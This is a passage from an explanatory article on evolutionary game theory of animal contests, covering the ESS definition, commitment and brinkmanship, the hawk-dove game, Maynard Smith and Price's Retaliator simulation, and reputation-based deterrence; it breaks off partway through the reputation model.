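# Evolutionary models of animal contests, and whether selection favours commitment to escalate

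## Why do animals so often hold back, and what does it mean for a strategy to be stable?

Animals of the same species compete for mates, food, territory and rank, and biologists call a direct encounter over such a resource a contest. To explain behaviour in contests and many other situations, biologists use evolutionary game theory to work out which ways of behaving lead to the most offspring when the result also depends on what the rest of the population does. The field began in the early 1970s with the question of why animals that could maim or kill a rival so often settle contests in less dangerous ways.

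*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) gives three examples of restrained fighting or inefficient weapons. In many snake species, males wrestle but never use their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash and push antler against antler, but a buck holds off when its opponent turns away and exposes an unprotected side. The Arabian oryx's horns are so long, and point so far backward, that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to use them on each other. These examples are puzzling because the winner of a fight gains mates or territory and passes on more genes than the loser, so one might expect natural selection to produce efficient weapons and fights to the death.

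An animal *escalates* when it uses tactics that can seriously injure its opponent, as when a snake bites. It *displays* when it threatens, postures or joins in a trial of strength with little risk of injury. The puzzle is why so many contests end without escalation.

### Restraint for the good of the species

Before 1973, the usual explanation was that restraint protects the species. Julian Huxley argued in 1956 that without conventional ways of fighting, many animals would be injured and the species' survival would be at risk. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz held much the same view, as Leimar and McNamara (2023) recount in *Game theory in biology*, their review of the field's first fifty years. This explanation relies on group selection, in which groups of restrained animals outlast or outgrow groups of unrestrained ones.

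Suppose every buck in a herd spares an opponent that turns its flank, and one buck is born that attacks instead. It wins contests that the others would have lost or prolonged, and it fathers more young, some of which inherit the habit. This may harm the herd, but the harm falls on restrained and unrestrained bucks alike, so it does not slow the spread of the habit within the herd. Group selection can preserve restraint only if unrestrained groups die out faster than unrestrained individuals take over restrained groups. Maynard Smith and Price did not rule this out, but they thought it likely only in rather special circumstances, whereas the anatomy and behaviour of limited fighting are found in a great many species.

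Kinship can explain some of this restraint. The biologist W. D. Hamilton pointed out in 1971 that an overly aggressive animal may injure its own relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Frank (1995) observes in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* that this explanation works only where group members are markedly more related to one another than to outsiders, and often they are not.

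Frank also reprints a 1969 argument by the psychiatrist John Price (no relation to George Price, who co-wrote the 1973 paper). It does not depend on benefits to groups or relatives. In a population where most animals yield in ritual contests and a few never do, the non-yielders beat every yielder they meet. Selection has not eliminated yielding because when two non-yielders meet, one or both are likely to die. Each strategy therefore does better when most other animals use the opposite one.

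Biologists call this *frequency dependence*, meaning that the success of a behaviour depends on how common it and its rivals are. John Price compared it to mimicry in butterflies. A harmless butterfly that looks like a poisonous one is safe from birds as long as such mimics are rare. Once they are common, birds learn that the pattern often means food, and the protection weakens. The best behaviour therefore depends on what the other animals are doing, and game theory is the mathematics of such problems.

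### What counts as a payoff

Economists built game theory for people who work out what a sensible opponent will do and choose the best reply. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, noted that it is difficult to apply to human conflicts because the theorist has to put money, injury and death on one scale of preference, and there is no obvious way to convert between them. In animal contests, the payoff of an outcome is its effect on fitness, meaning the animal's expected contribution of offspring to later generations. A biologist can therefore, in principle, compare a wound with a lost meal by how much each reduces fitness.

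When two birds dispute a territory too small for both, the loser usually breeds somewhere worse. The payoff for winning is therefore the breeding success the winner can expect in the disputed territory minus the success it could have expected in the second-best place. Both birds lose breeding time and energy in a long dispute.

The animals don't need to reason either. In Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, an interview recorded in 1997, Maynard Smith said of the typical animal player that "it's probably as thick as two planks". In this theory, a strategy is a rule of behaviour that an animal carries and its offspring tend to inherit. Rules that earn high payoffs become more common because their carriers breed more, so selection takes the place of the calculation in the economic theory.

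### The evolutionarily stable strategy

The question is then where the process comes to rest. An *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. Write E(I, J) for the average payoff to an animal that uses strategy I against an opponent that uses strategy J. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of two conditions holds:

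1. E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

Both conditions come from counting whom an animal is likely to meet. Take a large population that pairs off at random, in which a small fraction *e* uses J and the rest use I. The average payoffs are

- for I: (1 − *e*) E(I, I) + *e* E(I, J)
- for J: (1 − *e*) E(J, I) + *e* E(J, J)

When *e* is tiny, almost every opponent is an I, so the first term in each line determines which strategy does better. Under condition 1, I does better against I than J does, so J becomes rarer.

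If I and J do equally well against I, the first terms cancel and the outcome depends on the rare meetings with J. Suppose J behaves exactly like I, except that two J animals injure each other when they meet. While J is very rare, this almost never happens, and selection favours neither strategy. J may then become more common by *drift*, random change in the frequencies of strategies that earn equal payoffs. Once J animals meet regularly, their injuries lower J's average payoff below I's, and J becomes rarer again. Condition 2 ensures this by requiring that I does better against J than J does against itself. If J did better against itself than I does against J, J would spread and I would not be an ESS.

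An ESS is closely related to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium when played against itself, but condition 2 excludes some equilibria that a mutant strategy could gradually undermine.

An ESS need not be good for the population. Tree height is a familiar example, and *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2005) lists it among the conflicts to which biologists soon applied the theory. A forest of short trees would catch about as much light as a forest of tall ones and grow far less wood. But a taller tree in the short forest shades its neighbours and produces more seed, so the short forest does not last. Maynard Smith found a similar conflict between individual and group benefit in contests without injury, which the animal that displays longer wins. The group would do best if every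 contest ended almost at once, but at the ESS animals persist well beyond that point.

A game can also have more than one ESS. If everyone on a road keeps left, a driver who keeps right is likely to crash, and the reverse is true where everyone keeps right. Each habit satisfies condition 1, and which one a country has depends on its history. More generally, Maynard Smith noted that the ESS a population reaches may depend on its initial composition. A simple symmetric game with two pure strategies (fixed rules, with no random choice between them) always has an ESS, though it may be a mixture of the two. With three or more pure strategies there may be none, and when Maynard Smith simulated a population playing such a game, it cycled without settling.

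The definition also does not refer to genes. The ESS makes sense wherever successful rules get copied more often than unsuccessful ones. Frank quotes a 1969 grant proposal in which George Price wrote that the main requirement for a stable system of behaviour is that children should tend to behave like their parents. Price hoped for a general mathematics of selection that would cover chemistry and society as well as heredity.

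### A manuscript about antlers

According to the curriculum vitae that Frank reproduces, Price was a chemist who had worked on uranium analysis for the Manhattan Project. From 1957 to 1961 he tried to write a book, *No Easy Way*, on what the United States should do about Russia and China, but he gave it up because "the world kept changing faster than I could write about it". After some years at IBM, he moved to London in 1967 and taught himself evolutionary theory.

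According to *Birth of the first ESS* (2011), a history based partly on Price's rediscovered manuscript, Price sent the paper "Antlers, Intraspecific Combat, and Altruism" to *Nature* in August 1968. Sigmund gives the year as 1970, but according to Price's own grant proposal, *Nature* accepted the paper in February 1969 on condition that he shorten it, which he never did. Maynard Smith, who had refereed it, spent three months in Chicago working out the formal theory, found that Price had published nothing, and had to write to *Nature* for his address. Maynard Smith later said that the game theory and the definition of an ESS were his own, and that Price had supplied a verbal argument that the danger of retaliation keeps ritual fighting stable. Their joint paper supported that argument with a computer simulation.

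Leimar and McNamara think the retaliation idea came from Cold War deterrence theory, in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Price knew that literature, but the 1973 paper cites none of it, so the link is a good inference from his biography. Deterrence theorists had also worked on the harder question of why anyone would believe a threat that is ruinous to carry out, and biologists inherited that question along with the idea.

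### The advantage of being unable to yield

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book that first appeared in 1960, asks who backs up when two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver would rather reverse than stay stuck or collide, and each knows this of the other. The game of Chicken has the same structure. Two drivers, Anna and Ben, speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses face. Some illustrative payoffs to Anna (Ben's are the mirror image) are:

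| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Anna swerves | 0 | −1 |
| Anna goes straight | +1 | −10 |

Suppose Ben chooses first, and Anna chooses after seeing what he did. Anna announces that she will go straight whatever happens. If Ben believes her, he swerves, since −1 is better than −10. But if he goes straight anyway, Anna gets −1 by swerving and −10 by going straight, so she will swerve. Ben can foresee this, so he ignores her announcement, goes straight and wins.

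Game theorists say that Anna's threat fails *subgame perfection*, which requires that every threatened action be worth carrying out if the occasion arose. Schelling's book predates the term but contains the idea. A passenger who says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" will not be believed.

If Anna now pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where Ben can see, she can no longer swerve. Her threat to drive straight is true, so Ben swerves. Schelling's paradox is that the power to constrain an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself". This works only if Ben sees her do it before he has committed himself. If he is looking the other way, or has just thrown out his own wheel, both get −10.

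Anna can also put pressure on Ben with less risk to herself than by removing her steering wheel. Suppose she fits a device that locks her steering with a probability of one in five, and she will swerve if it does not lock. If Ben goes straight, he wins four times in five and crashes once in five, for an average payoff of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. Swerving gives him −1, so he swerves. If Anna has misjudged him and he is too drunk or too proud to give way, she loses 2.8 on average, compared with 10 if she had removed the steering wheel. This is *brinkmanship*: raising the shared risk of a disastrous fight to make the other side yield. It can work even when a threat of certain disaster would not be credible. Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that grows steeper towards the chasm, on which a person may slip despite trying to stand.

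An animal's temperament can commit it to fighting. An *escalation commitment* is a disposition to escalate, or to keep fighting, even when yielding would be better for the animal at that moment. A player who recalculates at every step cannot keep such a disposition, because giving way becomes the better choice as soon as the opponent stands firm. But selection acts on the average success of the animals with a disposition, over all their contests, and a committed fighter loses almost nothing when its opponent backs down at once. If most of the population gives way to an animal that plainly will not stop, a mutant too enraged to reconsider may leave more offspring than a prudent one, even though it would do better to yield in the few fights that go badly.

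A commitment to escalate deters opponents only if they recognise it before the damage is done, and announcing it is not enough. Maynard Smith remarked that if animals could settle contests by declaring how long they meant to continue, they would all declare that they meant to go on for ever. Maynard Smith and Price saw the same problem with rage. Once others avoid reckless fighters, animals benefit from looking reckless. A mutant that feigned rage but quit when the fight turned dangerous would get most of the benefits and few of the injuries. Once many animals are pretending, their opponents benefit from challenging them.

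The success of a strategy also depends on how common it is, which is called frequency dependence. A committed fighter does well among animals that yield, but as its descendants multiply, they meet each other more often, and neither backs down. How common they become before the losses cancel the gains depends on how much the prize is worth compared with the injury.

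## How many unconditional fighters does selection leave in a population?

The hawk-dove game gives a number for this. Biologists often credit the game to the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara point out that Maynard Smith and Price simulated a different set of strategies. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, set out the two-strategy version, in which a pair of animals contest a resource worth V to the winner. A *Hawk* escalates and fights on until its opponent retreats or one of them suffers a serious injury, which costs C. A *Dove* displays, and retreats unhurt if its opponent escalates. The average payoffs to the animal on the left are:

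| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes all of V without a fight. Two Doves display until one gives up, and each wins half the time. Maynard Smith and Parker treat the time this takes as negligible. Payoffs are added to a constant, the fitness that an animal owes to everything else it does, so the zero for a Dove that meets a Hawk means that the contest leaves its fitness unchanged, not that it has no offspring.

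### Where Hawks stop gaining

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the animals are Hawks and that animals meet at random. The average payoffs are

- for a Hawk: *p*(V − C)/2 + (1 − *p*)V
- for a Dove: (1 − *p*)V/2

Subtracting the Dove's average payoff from the Hawk's gives the Hawk's advantage, (V − *p*C)/2. Escalating raises an animal's chance of winning by one half, from zero to a half against a Hawk and from a half to one against a Dove, which is worth V/2. The animal also has an even chance of being injured, but only if its opponent is a Hawk, so its average loss from injury is *p*C/2.

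If V is less than C, Hawks do better than Doves when the share of Hawks is below V/C and worse when it is above. As long as both types are present, that share therefore moves towards V/C and stays there. If V is greater than C, Hawks do better at every share and selection eliminates the Doves. If V equals C, Hawks and Doves both average zero against Hawks. Hawk is still an ESS by the second condition of the definition, because a Hawk gets V against a Dove, while a Dove gets only V/2.

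If V = 4 and C = 10, two Hawks average −3 each, a Hawk gets 4 against a Dove, and two Doves average 2 each. The stable share of Hawks is 4/10, or 40%. At that share, a Hawk averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a Dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Two Hawks meet in 16% of contests, which escalate. A Hawk meets a Dove, which gives way, in 48%, and two Doves meet in the other 36%.

If all the animals were Doves, their average payoff would be 2. A London Review of Books review of Maynard Smith's 1982 book on evolutionary games pointed out that animals do worse on average at the equilibrium than in a population of Doves, but that selection cannot maintain such a population because Hawks can invade it.

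In *Evolutionary Game Theory*, Jones (2008) calculates a strategy's share in the next generation by multiplying its present share by its fitness and dividing by the mean fitness of the population. If every animal has a fitness of 10 before its contest and Hawks make up 10% of the population, a Hawk's fitness becomes 13.3 and a Dove's 11.8, and the Hawks' share rises to 11.1% in one generation. If Hawks instead make up 70%, a Hawk's fitness becomes 9.1 and a Dove's 10.6, and the Hawks' share falls to 66.7%.

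### Commitment pays while it is scarce

A Hawk is committed to escalating. It fights when it meets another Hawk, even though fighting gives it −3 on average and yielding would give it 0. This disposition survives because it also earns the Hawk 4 from every Dove, where a Dove would have earned 2.

A single Hawk among Doves never meets an opponent that fights back, and it gains twice as much per contest as they do. When Hawks make up 70% of the population, they lose 0.9 per contest on average, while Doves gain 0.6. In a population of almost all Hawks, a Dove always retreats and gets 0, which is better than the −3 that Hawks average against each other. So when V is less than C, selection keeps some unconditional fighters in the population but prevents them from replacing the Doves.

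A Hawk, like the driver who throws out the steering wheel, profits from its commitment only if its opponent gives way in time. In the basic game, Doves always get away before anyone is hurt. If one Dove in ten instead suffers the injury while retreating from a Hawk, Doves average −1 against Hawks, and the stable share of Hawks rises from 40% to 50%. More animals fight because retreat has become less attractive, although fighting is no safer.

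### Costlier injuries, fewer fights

At the stable share, two Hawks meet in (V/C)² of contests, and one of them pays C. The expected loss from injury per contest, counting both animals, is therefore (V/C)² × C = V²/C. In the example this is 1.6, or 0.8 per animal, which accounts for the difference between 2 and 1.2. Since C is in the denominator, a more costly injury reduces the total loss. With V fixed at 4, the results are:

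| Cost of injury (C) | Share of Hawks | Contests that become fights | Injury loss per contest | Mean payoff per animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 80% | 64% | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20% | 4% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 10% | 1% | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The loss is greatest when an injury reduces fitness by exactly as much as the prize raises it. Every animal is then a Hawk, and the injuries cancel all the winners' gains. With milder injuries, every contest is still a fight but does less harm.

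Selection takes time to reduce the losses from fighting. If C doubled from 10 to 20 while 40% of the animals were still Hawks, the loss per contest would at first double, from 1.6 to 3.2. Hawks would then average −0.8 and Doves 1.2, so the Hawks would decline to 20% over the following generations.

A more valuable prize makes fighting more common. With the cost of an injury, C, at 10, raising the value of the prize, V, from 4 to 8 doubles the share of Hawks to 80% and quadruples the share of contests that become fights to 64%. The mean payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.8, even though the prize is worth twice as much. The mean payoff, V/2 × (1 − V/C), is highest when the prize is worth half the cost of an injury.

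How much a population saves when injuries become more serious also depends on the choice to escalate being all or nothing. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a second game, "graduated risk", in which each animal has a highest level of danger it will accept. The contest becomes more dangerous until one animal is hurt or the more cautious one withdraws. When C is above V, the stable population is again a mixture, this time of animals with many different limits. An animal that withdraws before there is any danger gets 0, and all strategies in a stable mixture must have the same average payoff, so the population's average payoff is 0 for any C above V.

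The average loss from injuries therefore equals the full value of the prize. With V = 4 and C = 10, an animal gets hurt in 40% of contests, compared with 16% in the hawk-dove game. More severe injuries are still rarer, but the average total loss per contest stays at V. Losses are lower in the hawk-dove game because two Doves can settle a contest without risking injury or being outbid by a slightly bolder animal.

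### Fixed types and animals that randomise

The ratio V/C determines how often animals escalate, but not which ones do. Maynard Smith and Parker describe two possibilities. In the example, 40% of the animals might always escalate and 60% never, because they carry different genes. Or all the animals might be alike, each escalating at random in 40% of its contests. An animal that meets a stranger faces a 40% chance of escalation in both populations, so the average payoffs are the same.

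Only the randomising rule is an ESS in the strict sense. Call the rule I, and let a mutant J escalate with some other probability *p′*. Against I, escalating and displaying give the same payoff, so J does as well as I, and I is stable only if it does better against J than J does against itself. The difference E(I, J) − E(J, J) is (C/2)(V/C − *p′*)², which is positive for every *p′* other than V/C. For example, against a mutant that always escalates, the randomiser averages −1.2 and another such mutant averages −3.

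If animals can inherit only pure Hawk or pure Dove behaviour, neither strategy is an ESS while V is below C, because each can invade the other. Instead, a particular mix of Hawks and Doves is stable. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the usual term for this mix, an "evolutionarily stable state", which describes the population rather than any one animal's strategy.

Only the population of fixed types contains committed fighters, the four animals in ten that will fight in every contest of their lives, whatever the risk. A randomiser that escalates today may also fight to the finish, but it will probably give way tomorrow. Removing every animal that escalated today would end fighting among the fixed types until a new Hawk appeared. Among randomisers it would not change the rate of escalation, because the survivors have the same 40% chance of escalating as the animals removed.

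The fixed types need not differ genetically. *Little Peacemakers* notes that a mixed strategy can also be a single choice made during development. Genetically identical animals could grow up as lifelong Hawks or lifelong Doves, in the proportions set by the mixed strategy. Whether a population contains committed fighters therefore depends on how long each animal keeps its disposition, and genetic differences are only one way to make a disposition last.

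In an infinitely large population, selection favours neither fixed types nor randomisers, but real populations are finite, so chance makes a difference. In *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026) studied how pure Hawks, pure Doves and randomisers compete when V is half of C. Selection quickly brings the overall rate of escalation to 50%. Many mixes of the three types produce that rate, and the population drifts randomly among them until it loses one of the types.

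Drift favours the randomisers. If the three types start in equal numbers, Nunn and colleagues' formula gives randomisers a slightly better than even chance of taking over, compared with one in three under unbiased drift. Otherwise they die out, leaving both Hawks and Doves. A larger population does not improve the randomisers' odds. This bias explains a result that Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998) obtained by simulation in *Pure versus mixed strategists* and that earlier theory had not predicted.

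If left alone, a mixture of pure Hawks and Doves lasts for a time that grows exponentially with population size. However, a single randomiser has a small chance of displacing the mixture, whereas a few Hawks and Doves appearing among randomisers have almost no chance of displacing them. Nunn and colleagues therefore expect randomisers to predominate if mutation can produce them in one step. If mutations change the tendency to escalate only slightly, and pure Hawks are already present, selection for randomising is weak and the population can stay divided for a long time.

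Some bird species have lasting types that differ in aggression. In the white-throated sparrow, according to *Morph Matters*, genetic variants with white head stripes put more effort into defending territory than variants with tan stripes. *Is vigilance a personality trait?* reports that about 30% of wild Gouldian finches have red heads and about 70% black, and that the red-headed birds are more aggressive. The types also differ in other ways. Tan-striped sparrows do more parental care, and black-headed finches are more willing to explore a new object. The benefits of these other traits may keep both types in the population, so the 30% may not correspond to V/C.

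A proper test would have to show that the aggressive type does worse in contests as it becomes more common, and that the two types have equal success at the proportions found in nature. The introduction to *Genomic and neurobiological bases of variation in fighting strategies in gamecocks* says that empirical support for the classic hawk-dove scenario is lacking. The game is evidence that selection can hold a population at an intermediate level of aggression, but it is weaker evidence that selection does so in any particular species.

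### The assumptions behind V/C

The formula holds only if animals meet at random. If one meeting in ten were certain to be with an animal of the same type, as might happen when relatives live close together, Hawks would meet Hawks more often than they would by chance. Their stable share in the example would fall from 40% to about 29%.

It also requires a large population. In the simulations reported in *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, agents competed for a benefit of 6 at six different costs of fighting. The share of Hawks evolved to the predicted value at five of these costs. At the lowest, 6.5, the prediction was 92% Hawks, and the few remaining Doves disappeared by chance. The Hawks then lost 0.25 per contest on average, and the population died out. The extinction depends on contests making up most of an animal's fitness. If fitness also included the large constant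 that Maynard Smith and Parker allow for, a population of Hawks could survive such losses until mutation produced a new Dove.

*Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* drops the assumption that all animals have the same payoffs but keeps most of the other usual ones. In the standard game, two Hawks are equally likely to win, and neither can tell beforehand which is stronger. With V = 4 and C = 10, an animal that knew it would win more than 71% of its fights against a given opponent would do better to escalate, even if that opponent were certain to fight. Its opponent would do better to retreat, and a rule based on strength would replace the random mixture.

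The animals also have no memory, so a Dove cannot avoid an individual that has beaten it before, and bystanders learn nothing from watching a fight. The contestants have no visible roles, such as owner and intruder. Maynard Smith and Parker show that once animals can see such a difference, the mixture is no longer an ESS, and a convention based on the difference can replace it.

Finally, the game includes only Hawks, which fight whether or not they are attacked, and Doves, which always run from an attack. It leaves out animals that begin peacefully and fight back only if their opponent escalates, which was the strategy Price had in mind when he wrote about antlers.

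## Does a threat to fight back survive selection?

Maynard Smith and Price's *Retaliator* strategy displays first and escalates only if its opponent does. They concluded from their 1973 simulation that it is an ESS, but it does not meet their own definition of one. It fails because selection cannot maintain a willingness to fight back if nobody ever attacks, which is a general problem with threats.

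### The 1973 simulation

In the simulation, two equally strong animals take turns. At each move an animal can display, use a dangerous tactic or retreat, and a retreat ends the contest. Each dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and an injured animal always retreats. Winning is worth 60 and a serious injury costs 100. A dangerous move that causes no serious injury still leaves a scratch, which costs 2. Uninjured animals also gain up to 20 for the time and energy they save when a contest is short. Maynard Smith and Price compared five strategies:

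- *Mouse* only displays, and retreats from any dangerous move before it can be hurt. It is much the same as Dove.
- *Hawk* uses dangerous tactics until it wins or is injured.
- *Bully* attacks first and keeps attacking an opponent that only displays. If the opponent strikes back, Bully drops to display, and it retreats at the second blow.
- *Retaliator* displays, but answers every dangerous move with one of its own.
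- *Prober-Retaliator* behaves like Retaliator, except that it attacks without provocation on 5% of its moves. If the opponent fails to strike back, it goes on attacking. If the opponent does strike back, it returns to display.

They ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. Each row below gives the average payoffs that the five strategies earn against one kind of opponent:

| Opponent | Mouse earns | Hawk earns | Bully earns | Retaliator earns | Prober-Retaliator earns |
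|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

When nearly everyone uses one strategy, the success of any strategy depends almost entirely on its average payoff against that one. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averages −19.5, while a Mouse gets 19.5 by leaving early, so Hawk is not an evolutionarily stable strategy. In a population of Retaliators, a Hawk averages −18.1 and a Retaliator 29.0, so Hawks cannot spread.

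Retaliators do badly against Hawks, however, averaging −22.3, their lowest payoff against any opponent. Retaliation succeeds only because Hawks are rare once most animals retaliate.

A second reason for restraint, according to Maynard Smith and Price, is that an animal that retreats unhurt may still mate later. They noted that very large changes to the payoffs or the risk of injury could make Hawk stable. Leimar and McNamara now consider an animal's future prospects more important than the threat of retaliation in explaining which contests turn dangerous.

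### Mice among the Retaliators

A Mouse in a population of Retaliators averages 29.0, the same as a Retaliator does. Because of this tie, Retaliator is an ESS only if it meets the second condition, that Retaliators do better against Mice than Mice do against each other. It fails this condition because both average 29.0 there as well. The payoffs are equal because the animals behave identically in all these contests, displaying until they reach the maximum number of moves.

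Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS "since no other strategy does better, though Mouse does equally well". Yet they state the second condition for an ESS later in the same paper. Leimar and McNamara note that the numerical correctness of the result soon came into question, and J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves published a correction in 1975.

Under the payoffs in the table, the population could cycle instead. Mice can become more common among Retaliators by drift, since selection does not oppose them. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that once Mice exceed 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliators do better than Retaliators, because they discover which opponents will not fight back and take the prize from them. As Prober-Retaliators spread, Mice become rarer, because they average 17.2 against Prober-Retaliators, while Retaliators average 23.1. Once Mice are scarce, probing loses more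 than it gains, and Retaliators recover. Mice can then begin to drift upwards again.

So the threat to fight back can last in this population, although the proportions of the strategies keep changing. Hawks could invade a population of Mice and Retaliators only if Mice reached about 48% of it, whereas probing begins to spread when Mice are much rarer. Maynard Smith and Price also pointed out that a real population always includes some young, old, sick or injured animals that behave like Mice whatever they have inherited, so probers would always have some opponents to exploit.

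The same payoffs can also produce a much more violent outcome. In a mixture of about 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies, both strategies have an average payoff of 20.4. A rare Mouse among them would average 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4, so none of them can invade. The simulation therefore only partly supports Price's argument, because retaliation can limit fighting where it is already common, but selection will not necessarily make it common.

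### A threat that nobody tests

A smaller game with only Hawk, Dove and Retaliator makes the problem clearer. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Extension to any number of strategies*, a chapter of a textbook on simulating evolutionary games, use a prize worth 2 and an injury that costs 4:

| | against a Hawk | against a Dove | against a Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | −1 |
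| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retaliator | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Dove *weakly dominates* Retaliator, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better. The two score the same against Doves and against Retaliators, but against a Hawk, Dove gets 0 and Retaliator averages −1.

Suppose a population consists of Retaliators and a share *d* of Doves. Everyone's average payoff is 1. A rare Hawk would get 2 from each Dove and −1 from each Retaliator, for an average of 2*d* − (1 − *d*), or 3*d* − 1. This is more than 1 when *d* is above two thirds. Below that level, Hawks cannot invade, and the share of Doves changes by drift. If it drifts above two thirds, Hawks spread. Retaliators then earn less than Doves as long as Hawks are present, and the population ends up half Hawk and half Dove, as it would have without Retaliators.

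For other values of the prize and the injury, the critical share of Doves is C/(V + C). With a prize of V = 4 and an injury of C = 10, Hawks cannot invade until Doves make up 71% of the population. Worse injuries give more protection, because a Hawk has to meet more Doves to offset each fight with a Retaliator, but they don't stop the drift.

Jones plots two runs of this three-strategy game. One starts with equal numbers of each strategy and ends with two thirds Doves and one third Hawks. The other starts from a different mixture and ends with 69% Retaliators, 31% Doves and no Hawks. The second population stays at that mixture because his equations describe an infinite population, which has no drift, but a finite population could drift away from it.

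The economist Reinhard Selten, who introduced subgame perfection, studied this problem in the 1980s for games in which players move one after another. If everyone follows a strategy under which some situation never arises, a mutant that would act differently only in that situation does as well as everyone else, so the strategy cannot be an ESS. Selten dealt with this by assuming that players make rare mistakes, so that every situation arises occasionally and selection can act on how animals respond to it.

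Such tests do not help a Retaliator if the attackers are Hawks. When a Hawk attacks, fighting back is worth −1 and retreating is worth 0, so the threat fails subgame perfection, as does announcing in Chicken that one will drive straight on. Each mutant Hawk inflicts a loss on the Retaliators it meets but not on the Doves. Even when the Retaliators drive the Hawks out, the Doves' share has grown slightly, because Doves also benefit from the Hawks' absence without bearing the losses.

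Fighting back may be worthwhile if some attackers are Bullies, which give up when their opponent resists. Against a Bully, a Retaliator takes the whole prize, 2, while a Dove gets nothing. If a share *h* of attackers are Hawks and the rest are Bullies, fighting back earns 2(1 − *h*) − *h* on average. Retreating earns 0, so fighting back is better as long as fewer than two thirds of attackers are Hawks. The threat is then worth carrying out when an attack comes, even though the victim will do worse than if it had retreated when the attacker turns out to be a Hawk.

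This defends the 1973 result better than the original paper did. In the paper's payoff table, a Retaliator scores 41.8 less than a Mouse against a Hawk, but 37.6 more against a Bully and 5.9 more against a Prober-Retaliator. Among Retaliators, Hawks also do much worse than Bullies or Prober-Retaliators, so selection removes Hawks faster. If mutation produces all three at the same rate, most attackers present at any time will be ones that back down, and Retaliators will have a small average advantage over Mice, which allows selection to oppose drift.

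### Other ways to keep Retaliators

A slight advantage over Doves would also be enough to make Retaliator an ESS. If a Retaliator wins 55% of its contests with Doves, perhaps because an animal that is prepared to fight is a little slower to give up, then with a prize of 2 it averages 1.1 against a Dove, and the Dove averages 0.9. In a population of Retaliators, a Retaliator gets 1, a Dove 0.9 and a Hawk −1, so Retaliator satisfies the first condition. But the mixture of half Hawks and half Doves is also stable. Retaliators could not take it over, because a rare Retaliator would average only 0.05 there, while the residents average 0.5.

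Retaliators can also survive if animals deal mainly with their neighbours. Izquierdo and colleagues first simulated the three-strategy game with random encounters and occasional random changes of strategy. Even when every animal started as a Retaliator, Retaliators tended to disappear. The researchers then put the animals on a grid, where each one played its eight neighbours and copied whichever animal in the neighbourhood had earned most. Retaliators came to make up about half the population. When more frequent random changes produced more Hawks, Retaliator was still the most common strategy.

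Whether a lone Hawk spreads depends on its neighbours. In a block of Doves, it collects 2 from each of its eight neighbours, for a total of 16, while each neighbour earns 7, so all eight copy it. In a block of Retaliators, it gets −8 while each neighbour earns 6, so it copies one of them and becomes a Retaliator. Doves can invade a block of Hawks, because a lone Dove gets 0 while the Hawks around it get −5. Izquierdo and colleagues argue that clusters of Retaliators last longer than clusters of Hawks or Doves, though they consider this only part of the explanation. With random encounters, Doves everywhere benefit when Retaliators repel a Hawk, but on the grid a patch of Doves remains exposed to any Hawk that appears inside it.

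Retaliation also requires animals to distinguish an attack from a display. Maynard Smith and Price thought a sharp division between harmless and dangerous tactics would make this easier. A rule against using fangs on rivals is probably simpler for a snake to inherit than a rule that permits biting up to a certain force. Cattle have dangerous horns and charge clumsily, so any physical attack may be too risky. They rely heavily on stamping, pawing and bellowing, which rivals can do at a distance.

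Such contests cannot be entirely symbolic, though. If no animal ever backed a threat with force, a mutant that ignored threats would win every contest unharmed. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that fights between cats have many levels of danger and that each cat probes only one small step at a time, so its opponent can respond long before either is likely to die. If they are right, cats test one another's readiness to fight back often and at fairly low risk, and selection can maintain that readiness under these conditions. However, they gave no measurements to support the suggestion.

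### Fighting for a reputation

The models so far treat each contest separately. If other animals can find out how an individual responded to an earlier attack, a fight that leaves it worse off on average may still benefit it overall by preventing later attacks. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) examines this possibility in a game between a defender, who has something valuable, and a challenger, who can take it.

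If the challenger leaves the defender alone, the defender keeps the resource and the challenger gets nothing. If the challenger tries to take it, the defender can yield the resource or fight. Each side has an even chance of winning the resource in a fight, but the expected damage is greater than the expected gain, so both lose on average. In a single encounter, yielding is therefore the better response to an attack.

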